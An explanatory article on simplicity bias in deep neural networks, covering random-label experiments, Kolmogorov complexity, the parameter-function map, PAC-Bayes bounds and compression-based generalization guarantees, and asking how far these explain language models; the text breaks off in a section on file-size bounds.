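# Simplicity bias in deep networks and whether it explains how language models generalize

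## The puzzle of generalization and the terms used to discuss it

Simplicity bias is the tendency of a learning method to learn simple functions when many functions would fit its training data equally well. It is a leading explanation of why deep neural networks, the technology behind image recognition and chatbots, usually perform well on data they were not trained on. Researchers disagree about what "simple" should mean and how much the bias explains.

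A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. An input, such as the pixels of a photograph, passes through layers of arithmetic, and the last layer produces an output, such as a probability for each of ten labels. Training starts from random parameters. A loss function measures how wrong the outputs are on a set of examples with known answers, and gradient descent repeatedly adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The usual version, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), computes each adjustment from a small random batch of examples. The training loss is the average loss on the training examples. The test loss is the average on new examples not used in training, and a network generalizes to the extent that it does well on them. "New" has a narrow meaning here, because in the standard formalization test data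 come "from the very same process" as the training data (*Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*).

A language model is a network, almost always of the transformer type, that takes in text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every possible next token. In the first stage, pre-training, developers adjust the parameters $\theta$ to make the tokens that really came next as probable as possible. With the sign flipped, the objective that *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives for a text $x_1,\dots,x_T$ becomes a loss to be lowered:

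$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before position $t$. The result continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions, so developers train it further. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss on a smaller, chosen set, typically instructions paired with good responses. Reinforcement learning instead, in the description of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), rewards desirable outputs and penalizes undesirable ones. The stages differ enormously in size. For the open model Olmo 3 7B, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) lists 5.93 trillion tokens of pre-training and 45 billion of post-training, a ratio of about 130 to 1.

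### What classical theory leads one to expect

Suppose ten points on a graph lie roughly along a straight line, with some scatter. A straight line misses most of them slightly. A polynomial of degree nine passes through all ten exactly but swings wildly in between. Statisticians call this overfitting, because the curve fits the scatter along with the trend and so predicts an eleventh point poorly.

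*Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) sets out the theory behind this intuition. The theory concerns the model class, which is the set of functions a learner could return, and the capacity of that class, which is how flexibly it can fit arbitrary labels. (One standard measure of capacity, the VC dimension, is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way.) If the capacity is finite and there are enough examples, then with high probability every function in the class has a training error close to its true error. A good fit to the training data is then evidence of low true error, because a class with limited capacity would be unlikely to fit the data by luck. A class that can fit any labels would have fitted the data whether or not they contained a pattern, so its good fit is not evidence of low true error.

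Modern networks seem like they should generalize poorly. They are usually overparameterized, meaning they have more parameters than they need to fit their training data. They also often interpolate, meaning they fit every training example exactly.

### The random-label experiment

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested how far this flexibility goes. They took CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images, and replaced every training label with a random one, so that a dog might be labeled "airplane". Then they trained standard image networks on these labels, using the same settings as for the real ones. The networks fitted the random labels even though they had no relation to the images, and training took only a small constant factor longer. The figures below are for networks trained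 without explicit regularization, which refers to techniques meant to keep a network from fitting its training data too closely.

| Network | Parameters | Training accuracy, real labels | Test accuracy, real labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1,649,402 | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet (small version) | 1,387,786 | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
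| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Plain network, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Random guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.2% training accuracy on random labels without being tuned for the task. Networks also fitted images made of pure noise. When Zhang and colleagues scrambled only some of the labels, the networks still fitted all of them, and test error rose steadily with the share of wrong labels. The networks had evidently learned the remaining signal while memorizing the wrong labels individually.

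The capacity is unsurprising in hindsight, because a short theorem in the same paper shows that a two-layer network with $2n+d$ weights can produce any outputs on $n$ inputs of $d$ numbers each. For CIFAR-10, with images cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, that comes to about 102,000 weights, and the small Inception network has sixteen times as many. The theorem guarantees only that suitable weights exist, but the experiments showed that gradient descent finds them easily.

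Gradient descent can train networks to fit random labels almost perfectly. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain why this result rules out one defense of the classical account, namely that gradient descent reaches only a small, well-behaved part of the model class, so the effective capacity is low. If the reachable functions formed a simple class, the networks would fit random labels poorly.

Explicit regularization improves how well deep networks generalize, but it does not explain why they generalize at all. The common forms are weight decay (a penalty on large weights), dropout (switching off random units during training) and data augmentation (training on cropped or recoloured copies). On CIFAR-10, cropping and weight decay together raised the small Inception network's test accuracy only from 85.75% to 89.05%. The effect was much larger on ImageNet, where removing all three forms lowered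 test accuracy from 77.84% to 59.80%, but that is still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing.

None of this refutes the classical theorems, which give sufficient conditions for good generalization, so a learner that doesn't meet them may still do well. But the theorems do not explain the networks' success, and later work widened this gap between theory and practice. As Sterkenburg and colleagues recount, Belkin and colleagues described a pattern called double descent in 2019. As the model class grows, test error often falls, rises as the class becomes just large enough to interpolate the training data, and then falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum.

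It is less clear whether the puzzle applies to language models, because their pre-training data are so vast. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on random strings, where memorizing is the only way to lower the loss, and found that storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only 0.78 bits per parameter for its own transformers on random labels, so the constant depends on the set-up, though storage grew roughly in proportion to parameter count in both studies. At the higher rate, a model that Morris and colleagues mention, with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, could store about 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 500 tokens. Such a model cannot interpolate its pre-training data, but it has ample capacity to memorize a fine-tuning set of a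 few thousand examples. Limited capacity also does not determine what a model will do with text it has not seen.

### Why data alone never settle the answer

The last point does not depend on networks, as a toy case shows. Let the input be three bits and the output yes or no. There are 8 possible inputs, hence $2^8 = 256$ possible functions. Nilsson (1998), in *Introduction to Machine Learning*, observes that each new labelled input rules out exactly half of the remaining functions. After five labelled inputs, $256/2^5 = 8$ functions still fit the data perfectly. Here are three of them.

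| Input | Label in the data | "First bit is 1" | "First bit is 1, second is 0" | "First bit is 1, but not all three" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | no | no | no | no |
| 001 | no | no | no | no |
| 010 | no | no | no | no |
| 100 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 101 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 011 | unseen | no | no | no |
| 110 | unseen | yes | no | yes |
| 111 | unseen | yes | no | no |

On each unseen input, four of the eight surviving functions answer yes and four answer no, so the data don't favour either answer. A learner that still picks one has an inductive bias, which is whatever makes it choose one solution over others that fit the training data equally well. According to Nilsson, a learner can have such a bias by excluding some functions from the start, or by admitting them all and ranking them, for instance by simplicity. Most people would rank "first bit is 1" at the top. If the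 true function is "first bit is 1, second is 0", that choice gets two of the three unseen inputs wrong.

The no-free-lunch theorem, which Wolpert and Schaffer proved in the 1990s, generalizes the example by showing that every learning method is right on exactly half of the unseen inputs when its accuracy is averaged over all possible yes/no labellings, each counted equally. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, argue that this equal weighting amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, and that the theorem's more modest lesson is that any learner which works from data alone needs a bias. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, object that nearly all of the labellings in the average are patternless, whereas real datasets have structure.

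### Measuring simplicity

To make "patternless" exact, Goldblum and colleagues use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. Consider two strings:

`01010101010101010101010101010101`

`01101000111010010111000100110101`

Suppose each runs on to a million digits, the upper one by alternating and the lower one by coin tosses. A program of one line prints the upper string: write "01" half a million times. For the lower string there is almost certainly nothing much better than a program that contains all million digits. Strings of the lower kind are the rule. Of all strings of a given length, at most one in 1,024 has a program that is 11 or more bits shorter than the string itself. (The exact length depends on the programming language, which becomes important once simplicity has to explain something.)

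No procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so researchers use compression as a stand-in. If a compressed file plus its decompression program takes up $k$ bits, the true complexity is at most about $k$. A trained network can serve as the compressor. Arithmetic coding, a standard technique, turns the network's predictions into codes, and a label to which the network gave probability $p$ takes about $-\log_2 p$ bits. That is one bit at a probability of 50% and about 0.014 bits at 99%. The description length of the labels is the sum of these bits plus the bits needed to write down the network itself. The network has to be counted because one that has memorized random labels can encode them in almost no bits, but only by storing the information about them in its own description.

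Description length has rivals, and papers on simplicity bias often mean one of these other things by "simple":

- Short description: a few bits suffice to write the function down in some chosen code.
- Low frequency: the output varies slowly as the input moves, like a long wave rather than a ripple.
- Low sensitivity: changing one input symbol seldom changes the output.
- Small weights: the parameters have a small norm, usually the square root of the sum of their squares.

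These measures can give very different results for the same function. The parity function, which returns true when the input has an even number of 1s, has a very short description but the highest possible sensitivity, because flipping any bit flips the output.

Small weights have the clearest link to gradient descent, at least in linear models, whose output is a weighted sum of the inputs. Zhang and colleagues point out that if all weights start at zero, every update adds some multiple of a training input, so the final weights are a combination of training inputs. Only one such combination fits the data exactly, and it has the smallest norm of any exact fit. This preference is called an implicit bias because nobody built it in on purpose. But the norm predicted test error poorly even in their own example. When they fitted a set of handwritten digits exactly, switching from raw pixels to preprocessed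 images raised the norm from about 220 to 390, while test error fell from 1.2% to 0.6%.

### Three questions that need separate answers

Networks can fit training data with random labels, so they could easily overfit real data too. The puzzle is why they end up with functions that generalize rather than one of the many bad functions that fit the same data. A bias towards simple functions, shared by all ordinary networks, is at least the right kind of answer.

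Why one network generalizes better than another is a separate question. On real CIFAR-10 labels, the small Inception network and the plain three-layer network both reached 100% training accuracy, with similar numbers of parameters and no regularization. On test images, the Inception network scored 85.75% and the three-layer network 52.39%. A bias that both networks share cannot account for this 33-point gap. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their own account, based on small weights, does not explain why some architectures generalize better than others.

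A model may also behave unexpectedly on out-of-distribution inputs, those unlike anything it saw in training. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish this from ordinary poor generalization, and the toy example shows why. If the source of the data only ever produced the five labelled inputs, all eight surviving functions would have a perfect test score, but they would still disagree about 110. Language models face such inputs all the time. The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* reports that when researchers alter the logic of a familiar brainteaser so that the answer becomes trivial, models often give the memorized answer to the original.

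## The view that a network's architecture favours simple functions

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), physicists at the University of Oxford, argue in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* that the bias comes from the network itself and exists before any training. They found that when a network's parameters are random, it computes a given simple function vastly more often than a given complicated one. In their view, gradient descent finds simple functions mainly because so many parameter settings produce them.

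### Random parameters and the functions they produce

Every parameter setting $\theta$ makes a network compute some function $f_\theta$. Valle Pérez and colleagues call the rule that leads from $\theta$ to $f_\theta$ the parameter-function map. Many settings lead to the same function, since changing one weight by a millionth will usually leave every yes/no answer as it was. If one draws the parameters from a distribution $P_{\text{par}}(\theta)$, typically a bell curve centred on zero, the probability of ending up with $f$ is

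$$P(f) = \int \mathbb{1}[f_\theta = f]\, P_{\text{par}}(\theta)\, d\theta$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. This is the prior over functions, so called because it describes the network before it has met any data.

The simplest way to estimate $P(f)$ is to draw many random networks and count how often each function appears. Valle Pérez and colleagues did this with a network that has seven yes/no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one yes/no output. Each unit applied the ReLU activation function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Seven bits make 128 possible inputs and therefore $2^{128}$, or about $3\times10^{38}$, possible functions, almost all of which this network can express. Some functions came up repeatedly in a sample of ten billion networks, whereas if all functions were equally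 likely, the sample would almost certainly contain no repeats. The frequencies followed Zipf's law, with the $r$-th most common function having a probability of about $1/(89r)$. If the law holds for all $2^{128}$ functions, their probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, but a sample of ten billion can only check about the top ten of those orders.

The common functions were also simple. To measure this, the group wrote each function's outputs for all 128 inputs, in order, as a string of zeros and ones, and ran a Lempel-Ziv compressor over it. The compressor scans the string and adds each new pattern to a dictionary, so a repetitive string needs few entries. Every high-probability function had a low Lempel-Ziv complexity. Other measures showed the same trend, including the size of the smallest logical formula for the function and the sensitivity of its output to changes in the input. A larger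 image network, tested on 1,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, also showed the trend.

### The coding theorem behind the bound

The theoretical argument comes from the study of Kolmogorov complexity. Imagine feeding a computer $U$ a program made of coin tosses. A particular program of $\ell$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-\ell}$, so the chance that the computer prints a given string $x$ is a sum over all the programs that print it. In the notation of *A Geometric Coding Theorem* (2026):

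$$m(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

A string of a million binary digits that has a 100-bit program therefore has a probability of at least $2^{-100}$. Tossing a coin for each digit would produce it with probability $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* (2026) points out that one short program is enough to make an output likely. Levin's coding theorem of 1974 proves the harder converse, that an output is likely only if it has a short program. Up to a constant factor, $m(x) \approx 2^{-K(x)}$, where $K(x)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $x$.

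A neural network is not a general-purpose computer, and its parameters are not programs. But Dingle, Camargo and Louis had derived a weaker relative of the theorem for ordinary input-output maps, and Valle Pérez and colleagues applied it to the parameter-function map:

$$P(f) \lesssim 2^{-a\tilde K(f)+b}$$

Here $\tilde K(f)$ is a computable stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, such as the Lempel-Ziv measure, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the map but not on $f$.

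The bound follows from a way of encoding functions. Suppose a map with a short description produces $f$ with probability 1/1,000. A program could run the map on every (rounded) parameter setting, count how often each function appears, and give the most common functions the shortest code names. With an efficient code, the name for $f$ takes about $\log_2 1000 \approx 10$ bits. The complexity of $f$ is then at most about 10 bits plus the length of the map's description. So if that description is short, a function of high complexity cannot have a high probability.

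Valle Pérez and colleagues list five conditions for this kind of bias:

- The map is simple, with a description much shorter than that of a typical output.
- It has many more inputs than outputs, so that probabilities can differ.
- It has a large number of outputs.
- It is nonlinear.
- It does not mostly produce pseudorandom outputs, such as the digits of $\pi$, which have short programs that ordinary compressors cannot find.

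Networks seem to meet the conditions. The map from parameters to functions can be described as "read the parameters, put them into the architecture, evaluate it on every input", and the length of that description grows only with the logarithm of the number of input bits $n$, whereas a typical function on those inputs takes $2^n$ bits to write down. The researchers called the condition about pseudorandom outputs the least understood, and their only evidence that networks meet it was that they found no function that was both frequent and complex.

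The bound limits how probable each complex function can be, but, as *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (2019) stresses, it sets no minimum probability for simple ones. Many maps have simple outputs that are rare. The argument also does not prove that a given map is biased. Valle Pérez and colleagues claim only that if there is a bias, it will follow this pattern. According to *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022), it is still not fully understood which systems show the bias. Experiments have found it in networks, and the theory makes that finding less surprising.

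### The counting problem

There is an obvious objection. Even if every simple function is more probable than every complex one, a random network may still be likely to compute something complex, because complex functions are so much more numerous. The number of functions of complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$. If the probability of each falls as $2^{-\alpha K}$, the probability that a random network lands somewhere at complexity $K$ is

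$$P(K) \propto 2^{K} \times 2^{-\alpha K} = 2^{(1-\alpha)K}$$

If $\alpha = 0.9$, each function with a complexity of 120 bits is $2^{90}$ times less likely than each function with a complexity of 20 bits. But there are $2^{100}$ times as many 120-bit functions, so the network is about a thousand times more likely to compute a 120-bit function than a 20-bit one. The difference in number cancels the difference in probability only when $\alpha = 1$.

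Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, measured $P(K)$ directly and found it nearly flat for a network with ordinary initial weights. The bias in $P(f)$ was just strong enough to cancel the growth in the number of functions as complexity increases.

A flat $P(K)$ makes the network about as likely to land at a high complexity as at a low one, but a rough calculation shows that this is enough of a preference for simplicity once there are data. Suppose the true function on seven bits has a complexity of 30, the possible complexities run up to 128, and the training set has 64 examples. With a flat $P(K)$, the true function has a prior probability of about $2^{-30}/128 = 2^{-37}$. A typical complex function matches the 64 labels only by luck, with probability $2^{-64}$, so the complex functions that fit the data have a total prior probability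 of no more than about $2^{-64}$. The true function outweighs them by more than a hundred million to one. Close relatives of the true function also fit the data, but they make few mistakes. If the bias is weakened to $\alpha = 0.5$, nearly all the prior probability moves to the most complex functions. The true function is left with about $2^{-81}$, and functions that fit by luck outweigh it by about a hundred thousand to one.

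### Weakening the bias on purpose

Earlier studies had shown that networks are biased towards simplicity and that they generalize, but not that one causes the other, because researchers had no good way to vary the bias. Mingard and colleagues found a way to vary it in networks that use tanh, an S-shaped activation function that levels off for large inputs. They drew the initial weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma_w$. When $\sigma_w$ is large, small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer until similar inputs produce unrelated outputs. The simplicity bias weakens in this regime, which physicists call chaotic. In ReLU networks, the bias hardly changes with $\sigma_w$.

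The test network had ten layers of 40 units and again computed functions of seven bits. The group drew $10^8$ random parameter settings to estimate each prior. A considerable bias remained even at $\sigma_w = 8$, where they estimated that the simplest functions were about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average function. But the average probability is $2^{-128}$, or about $3\times10^{-39}$, so the simplest functions each had a probability of only around $3\times10^{-14}$. $P(K)$ was no longer flat and rose steeply towards complex functions.

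They then trained the networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until every training answer was right, and tested them on the other 64. About $2\times10^{19}$ functions ($2^{64}$) fit such a training set. For each target function, they repeated the training from 1,000 random starting points.

The $\sigma_w = 1$ network made far fewer errors than the $\sigma_w = 8$ network on simple targets, but both did badly on very complex ones. As expected, the most common solution at $\sigma_w = 1$ was typically simpler than the target, while the solutions at $\sigma_w = 8$ were typically more complex. A learner that picked uniformly among all functions that fit the training data did no better than chance.

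This result also shows how little the coding theorem settles by itself. The description of the map is as short at $\sigma_w = 8$ as at $\sigma_w = 1$, and complex functions remain individually improbable, as the bound requires. What differs is how far the simple functions fall below the ceiling, and the bound does not determine that. (One could reply that a chaotic network breaks the condition about pseudorandom outputs, but then the least understood of the five conditions carries most of the weight.)

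A further experiment connects this to classical theory. Mingard and colleagues put a cap on complexity, discarding every solution more complex than some limit $K_M$, now with 100 training examples. With the cap below the target's complexity, the learners typically could not fit the training data. Error was lowest when the cap equalled the target's complexity. As the cap rose further, the error of the unbiased learner grew in a straight line, which is what classical theory predicts. With confidence $1-\delta$, its bound on the error $\epsilon$ after $m$ examples is

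$$\epsilon \le \frac{\ln |\mathcal{H}_{\le K_M}| + \ln(1/\delta)}{m}$$

where $|\mathcal{H}_{\le K_M}|$, the number of functions under the cap, grows roughly as $2^{K_M}$. The $\sigma_w = 1$ network behaved differently, and its error barely changed when the cap rose above the target's complexity. Complex solutions were now allowed, but the network almost never landed on them. Its bias did the work that a limit on capacity does in the classical account.

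The same pattern appeared on images. The group trained fully connected tanh networks on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and on 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. Test error rose with $\sigma_w$ and with the number of layers, both of which push a network further into the chaotic regime. When the group scrambled a quarter or a half of the MNIST labels, which makes the target more complex, the more strongly biased network lost much of its advantage. These networks are too large for the full calculation possible in the seven-bit case, so the argument for images rests on the similarity between these results and the seven-bit ones.

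### From the prior to a prediction

Changing $\sigma_w$ also changes how training proceeds, so the comparison does not fully isolate the prior. Mingard and colleagues therefore tried to predict the outcome of training from the prior alone, using Bayes' rule. For a training set $S$ that the network fits exactly, the rule takes a simple form:

$$P(f\mid S) = \begin{cases} P(f)/P(S) & \text{if } f \text{ fits } S\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases} \qquad P(S) = \sum_{f \text{ fits } S} P(f)$$

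In the three-bit example, eight functions fit the data equally well. Bayes' rule divides the probability among them in proportion to their priors, so any bias in the prior carries over to the posterior.

A function that is wrong on a fraction $\epsilon$ of inputs fits $m$ random examples with probability $(1-\epsilon)^m$. At 10% error and 64 examples, that is about 1 in 850. For each level of complexity, Mingard and colleagues averaged this probability over the five most accurate functions at that level and multiplied it by $P(K)$ to predict the distribution of the learned function's complexity. They then trained networks with a variant of SGD from 1,000 starting points. The prediction, which was calculated without gradient descent, reproduced the main trends across targets of different complexity, different training-set sizes and both values of $\sigma_w$.

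It requires knowing the target function, because errors are measured against that function. Nobody could therefore use it to forecast performance on a real task. It also assumes that SGD finds a given function about as often as random sampling would. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) offers evidence for this assumption from up to a million trained networks per experiment, but whether that evidence suffices is disputed.

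The quantity $P(S)$, called the marginal likelihood, gives a more practical handle on generalization. It is the probability that a network with random parameters gets every training label right, and it does not depend on knowing the target. Valle Pérez and colleagues used a theorem from PAC-Bayes theory, a branch of learning theory that derives error guarantees from a prior. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of $m$ training examples,

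$$-\ln(1-\epsilon) \le \frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(S)} + \ln\frac{2m}{\delta}}{m-1}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the expected test error of a function drawn from the Bayesian distribution above. For small errors and large training sets this comes down to $\epsilon \lesssim \ln(1/P(S))/m$. The more readily random networks produce the training labels, the lower the guaranteed error. Nothing in the formula counts parameters, so the guarantee need not get worse as the network grows.

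$P(S)$ is far too small to estimate by sampling, so the group calculated it with a Gaussian process, a mathematical model that very wide random networks approach and that has a workable formula for the probabilities. The results below are for 10,000 training images, with each dataset's ten classes merged into two so that guessing gives 50% error.

| Dataset | Network | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
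| MNIST (digits) | Convolutional | 2.3% | 13.4% |
| MNIST (digits) | Fully connected | 3.1% | 16.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Convolutional | 7.1% | 17.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Fully connected | 7.0% | 18.8% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | Convolutional | 32.0% | 48.5% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | Fully connected | 34.1% | 51.8% |

By the formula, the 13.4% bound corresponds to a $P(S)$ of roughly $10^{-620}$. If all labellings of 10,000 images were equally likely, each would have a much smaller probability, about $10^{-3010}$.

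The bounds put the datasets in the right order of difficulty, and they rose when the group scrambled labels, as the real errors did. But they are loose guarantees. On CIFAR-10 they are hardly better than guessing for one network and worse than guessing for the other. They also depend on the weight variance assumed for the Gaussian process. With a standard deviation of 1.0 for the fully connected network, the bounds put MNIST and Fashion-MNIST in the wrong order. When the group used the variance measured in trained networks, the bounds exceeded 50% throughout. The group suggests that SGD may be adding a useful bias that the prior misses.

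*Generalization bounds for deep learning* (Valle-Pérez and Louis, 2020) derives a version of the bound that is optimal up to a constant factor for very large training sets, provided that test error falls as a power of the number of examples. *Position* (2025) finds many other measures of generalization fragile, but reports that this one tracks both the difficulty of a dataset and the rate at which error falls with more data. It adds that once a network fits its training set, the bound does not depend on the path that training took. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022), however, concludes that the best PAC-Bayes bounds in deep learning have only a limited connection to generalization.

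### Which components create the bias

Not all architectures share this bias. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) gave many kinds of network random weights and evaluated each on a grid of points, so that the outputs of a two-input network formed an image. They measured the images' high-frequency content, the order of the polynomials needed to describe them, and their compressibility. ReLU networks produced smooth, simple images at every depth and weight scale tested. With tanh, sine or Gaussian activation functions, complexity rose sharply as the weights or the depth increased.

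| Effect on the complexity of random networks | Components |
|---|---|
| Lower | ReLU and similar activation functions; small weights; layer normalization (rescaling the signals in each layer); residual connections (letting signals bypass a layer) |
| None | Number of units per layer; size of the bias terms |
| Higher | Other activation functions; large weights; depth; multiplying signals together, as transformers do |

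Depth belongs in the last row, except that it made no difference in plain ReLU networks. Teney and colleagues also built a network that, with random weights, produces functions containing all frequencies equally. Gradient descent can train this network like any other, but they found it practically useless.

Teney and colleagues also showed that the bias can be a handicap. They trained networks to add up several whole numbers and decide whether the remainder after division by $M$ is small, for $M$ = 10, 7 and 4. The smaller $M$ is, the more often the right answer flips as the sum grows. A ReLU network learned the $M = 10$ version, but on the other two it could reach perfect training accuracy and still fail on new inputs. Some networks with other activation functions solved all three versions once the researchers had tuned a multiplier that shifts the bias towards complexity. Others failed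 at every setting, so a suitable level of complexity helps but is not sufficient. The rule for $M = 4$ takes one line to write down, yet the ReLU networks did not find it, so a short description does not guarantee that a network will learn a rule.

In a follow-up, *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested how often real tasks call for a different bias by having an algorithm design the activation function for each of more than 20 datasets. For image classification, this brought almost no improvement, and when the algorithm started from ReLU it arrived at a curve much like GELU, a smooth variant already in wide use. For tabular data and for predicting numerical values, it found activation functions that generalized better by making more complex functions easier to learn. They infer that researchers had tuned their networks to images by trial and error.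 If so, the match between network and data that the Oxford group set out to explain exists partly because researchers selected networks that suited their data.

Transformers contain components from both ends of the table. Teney and colleagues sampled 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens from untrained versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, using new random weights for each sequence. The sequences were fairly compressible. Replacing the model's activation function with ReLU made them simpler still, while tanh or sine made them more complex, much as in the small networks.

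### An exact result on depth

All these findings come from sampling. *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor* (Fink, 2026) studies a system simple enough to solve exactly. It has layers of $k$ nodes, and each node computes a randomly chosen yes/no function of all $k$ nodes below it. Fink asks which function of the original $k$ inputs comes out at the top. For $k = 2$ there are 16 possibilities, and *Exact distribution of the output of a deep-layered machine* (Fink, 2026) gives their probabilities as fractions, which convert to these percentages.

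| Layers | "Always no" or "always yes" (each) | One or three yeses in four, such as "a and b" (each) | Two yeses in four, such as "a" or "exactly one of a and b" (each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.3% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| 2 | 16.6% | 5.3% | 4.1% |
| 3 | 24.9% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| 4 | 31.2% | 3.0% | 2.3% |

To see why, imagine adding a layer at the bottom of the machine that gives each of the $2^k$ possible inputs an answer picked at random from the old machine's list. If a fraction $q$ of the old answers are yes, each new answer is yes with probability $q$, independently of the rest. The fraction moves up or down at random with every added layer, and once it reaches 0 or 1 it stays there.

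Fink shows that depth has two effects. Among the functions that are not constant, probability shifts towards lopsided ones until every number of yeses is about equally likely. With four inputs, there are 12,870 functions with eight yeses and only 16 with one, so each of the 16 is then about 800 times as likely as each of the 12,870. This resembles the flat $P(K)$ that Mingard and colleagues measured. More slowly, probability also shifts from all other functions to the two constant ones. The bias is therefore strongest at a critical depth of about $1.4 \times 2^k$ layers for $k$ inputs, or about 180 layers for seven inputs. Beyond that depth, the machine computes almost nothing but "always yes" and "always no".

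"Simple" here means only lopsided. In the last column of the table, copying the first input is as likely as "exactly one of a and b", though most people would call copying simpler. In the tanh networks of Teney and of Mingard, adding layers can instead increase complexity. Fink conjectures that repeatedly applying irreversible local rules produces a bias towards simplicity in general, but the chaotic networks suggest that the details of the rules matter a good deal.

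### Why networks generalize at all, and why some do better

The Oxford group states the limits of its explanation. Mingard and colleagues address only why networks generalize at all, which they call the "1st-order question". They set aside the "2nd-order question" of how to make a network that already generalizes do better. Valle Pérez and colleagues likewise write that they cannot yet explain the effect of the tricks used in practice, most of which they say improve accuracy by a few percent.

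Architectures can differ widely in performance, as the 33-point gap between the Inception network and the plain network on CIFAR-10 shows. In principle, a different prior for each architecture might account for such gaps. But in the 2018 bounds, the convolutional network's advantage over the fully connected one on CIFAR-10 was only about three points, and real error differed by two, so those experiments offer little evidence either way. Mingard and colleagues think that much of the recent progress in large language models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the training method introduces, beyond the initial simplicity bias.

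## The view that compression explains language models too

The Oxford group measured small networks' prior over functions by drawing many random versions of them, but nobody can draw enough versions of a large transformer to do the same. A second argument for simplicity bias avoids this problem because it is based on the network after training. If one can compress the trained network into a short file that still fits the data, a theorem limits how much worse it can do on new data from the same source than on the training data. The theorem holds for networks of any size, so it could extend the explanation to language models.

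Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that good generalization needs a model flexible enough to fit almost anything, together with a soft preference for simple solutions, one that ranks solutions without excluding any. Wilson's running example is a polynomial $f(x)=\sum_j w_j x^j$ of very high degree, trained to minimize

$$\text{misfit to the data} + \sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2, \qquad \gamma > 1$$

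With $\gamma = 2$, the penalty on a coefficient of a given size is 1,024 times as large for $x^{10}$ as for the constant term. If the data lie on a straight line, the polynomial becomes a straight line, and it uses higher powers only when they are needed to fit the data. A polynomial of degree 150 with a penalty of this kind fit both simple and complicated data reasonably well, yet it could also fit pure noise exactly. In a separate test on three target functions, a penalized polynomial of degree 15 did at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalized polynomial of degree 15, however many training points there were.

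Wilson concludes that the random-label experiment revealed nothing peculiar to neural networks and that "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization". But the usual loss of a neural network contains no penalty on complexity, so Wilson's argument depends on showing that training produces simple solutions anyway. Wilson measures simplicity by compressed size.

### From file size to a guarantee

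Suppose we fix a code before seeing any data. The code assigns every possible model $h$ a file of $L(h)$ bits, and no file is the beginning of another. The numbers $2^{-L(h)}$ then add up to at most 1 (Kraft's inequality), so we can use them as prior probabilities. Suppose also that the $n$ training examples are independent draws from one source, and that the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one.

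Take a single model that we chose in advance. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the chance that its true error exceeds its training error by more than $t$ is at most $e^{-2nt^2}$. Training, however, picks a model after seeing the data, so we need a guarantee that holds for all models at once. We can get one by giving each model its own margin $t$, wide enough that its chance of exceeding the margin is at most $\delta\, 2^{-L}$. Setting $e^{-2nt^2} = \delta\, 2^{-L}$ and solving for $t$ gives the margin. The chances for all the models add up to at most $\delta$, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ every model, including the one that training picks, satisfies

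$$\text{true error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{L \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The margin depends mainly on the number of bits in the file per training example. At 95% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$), the margin is as follows.

| File size $L$ | Examples $n$ | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million bits | 10 million | 0.19 |
| 1 million bits | 100 million | 0.06 |
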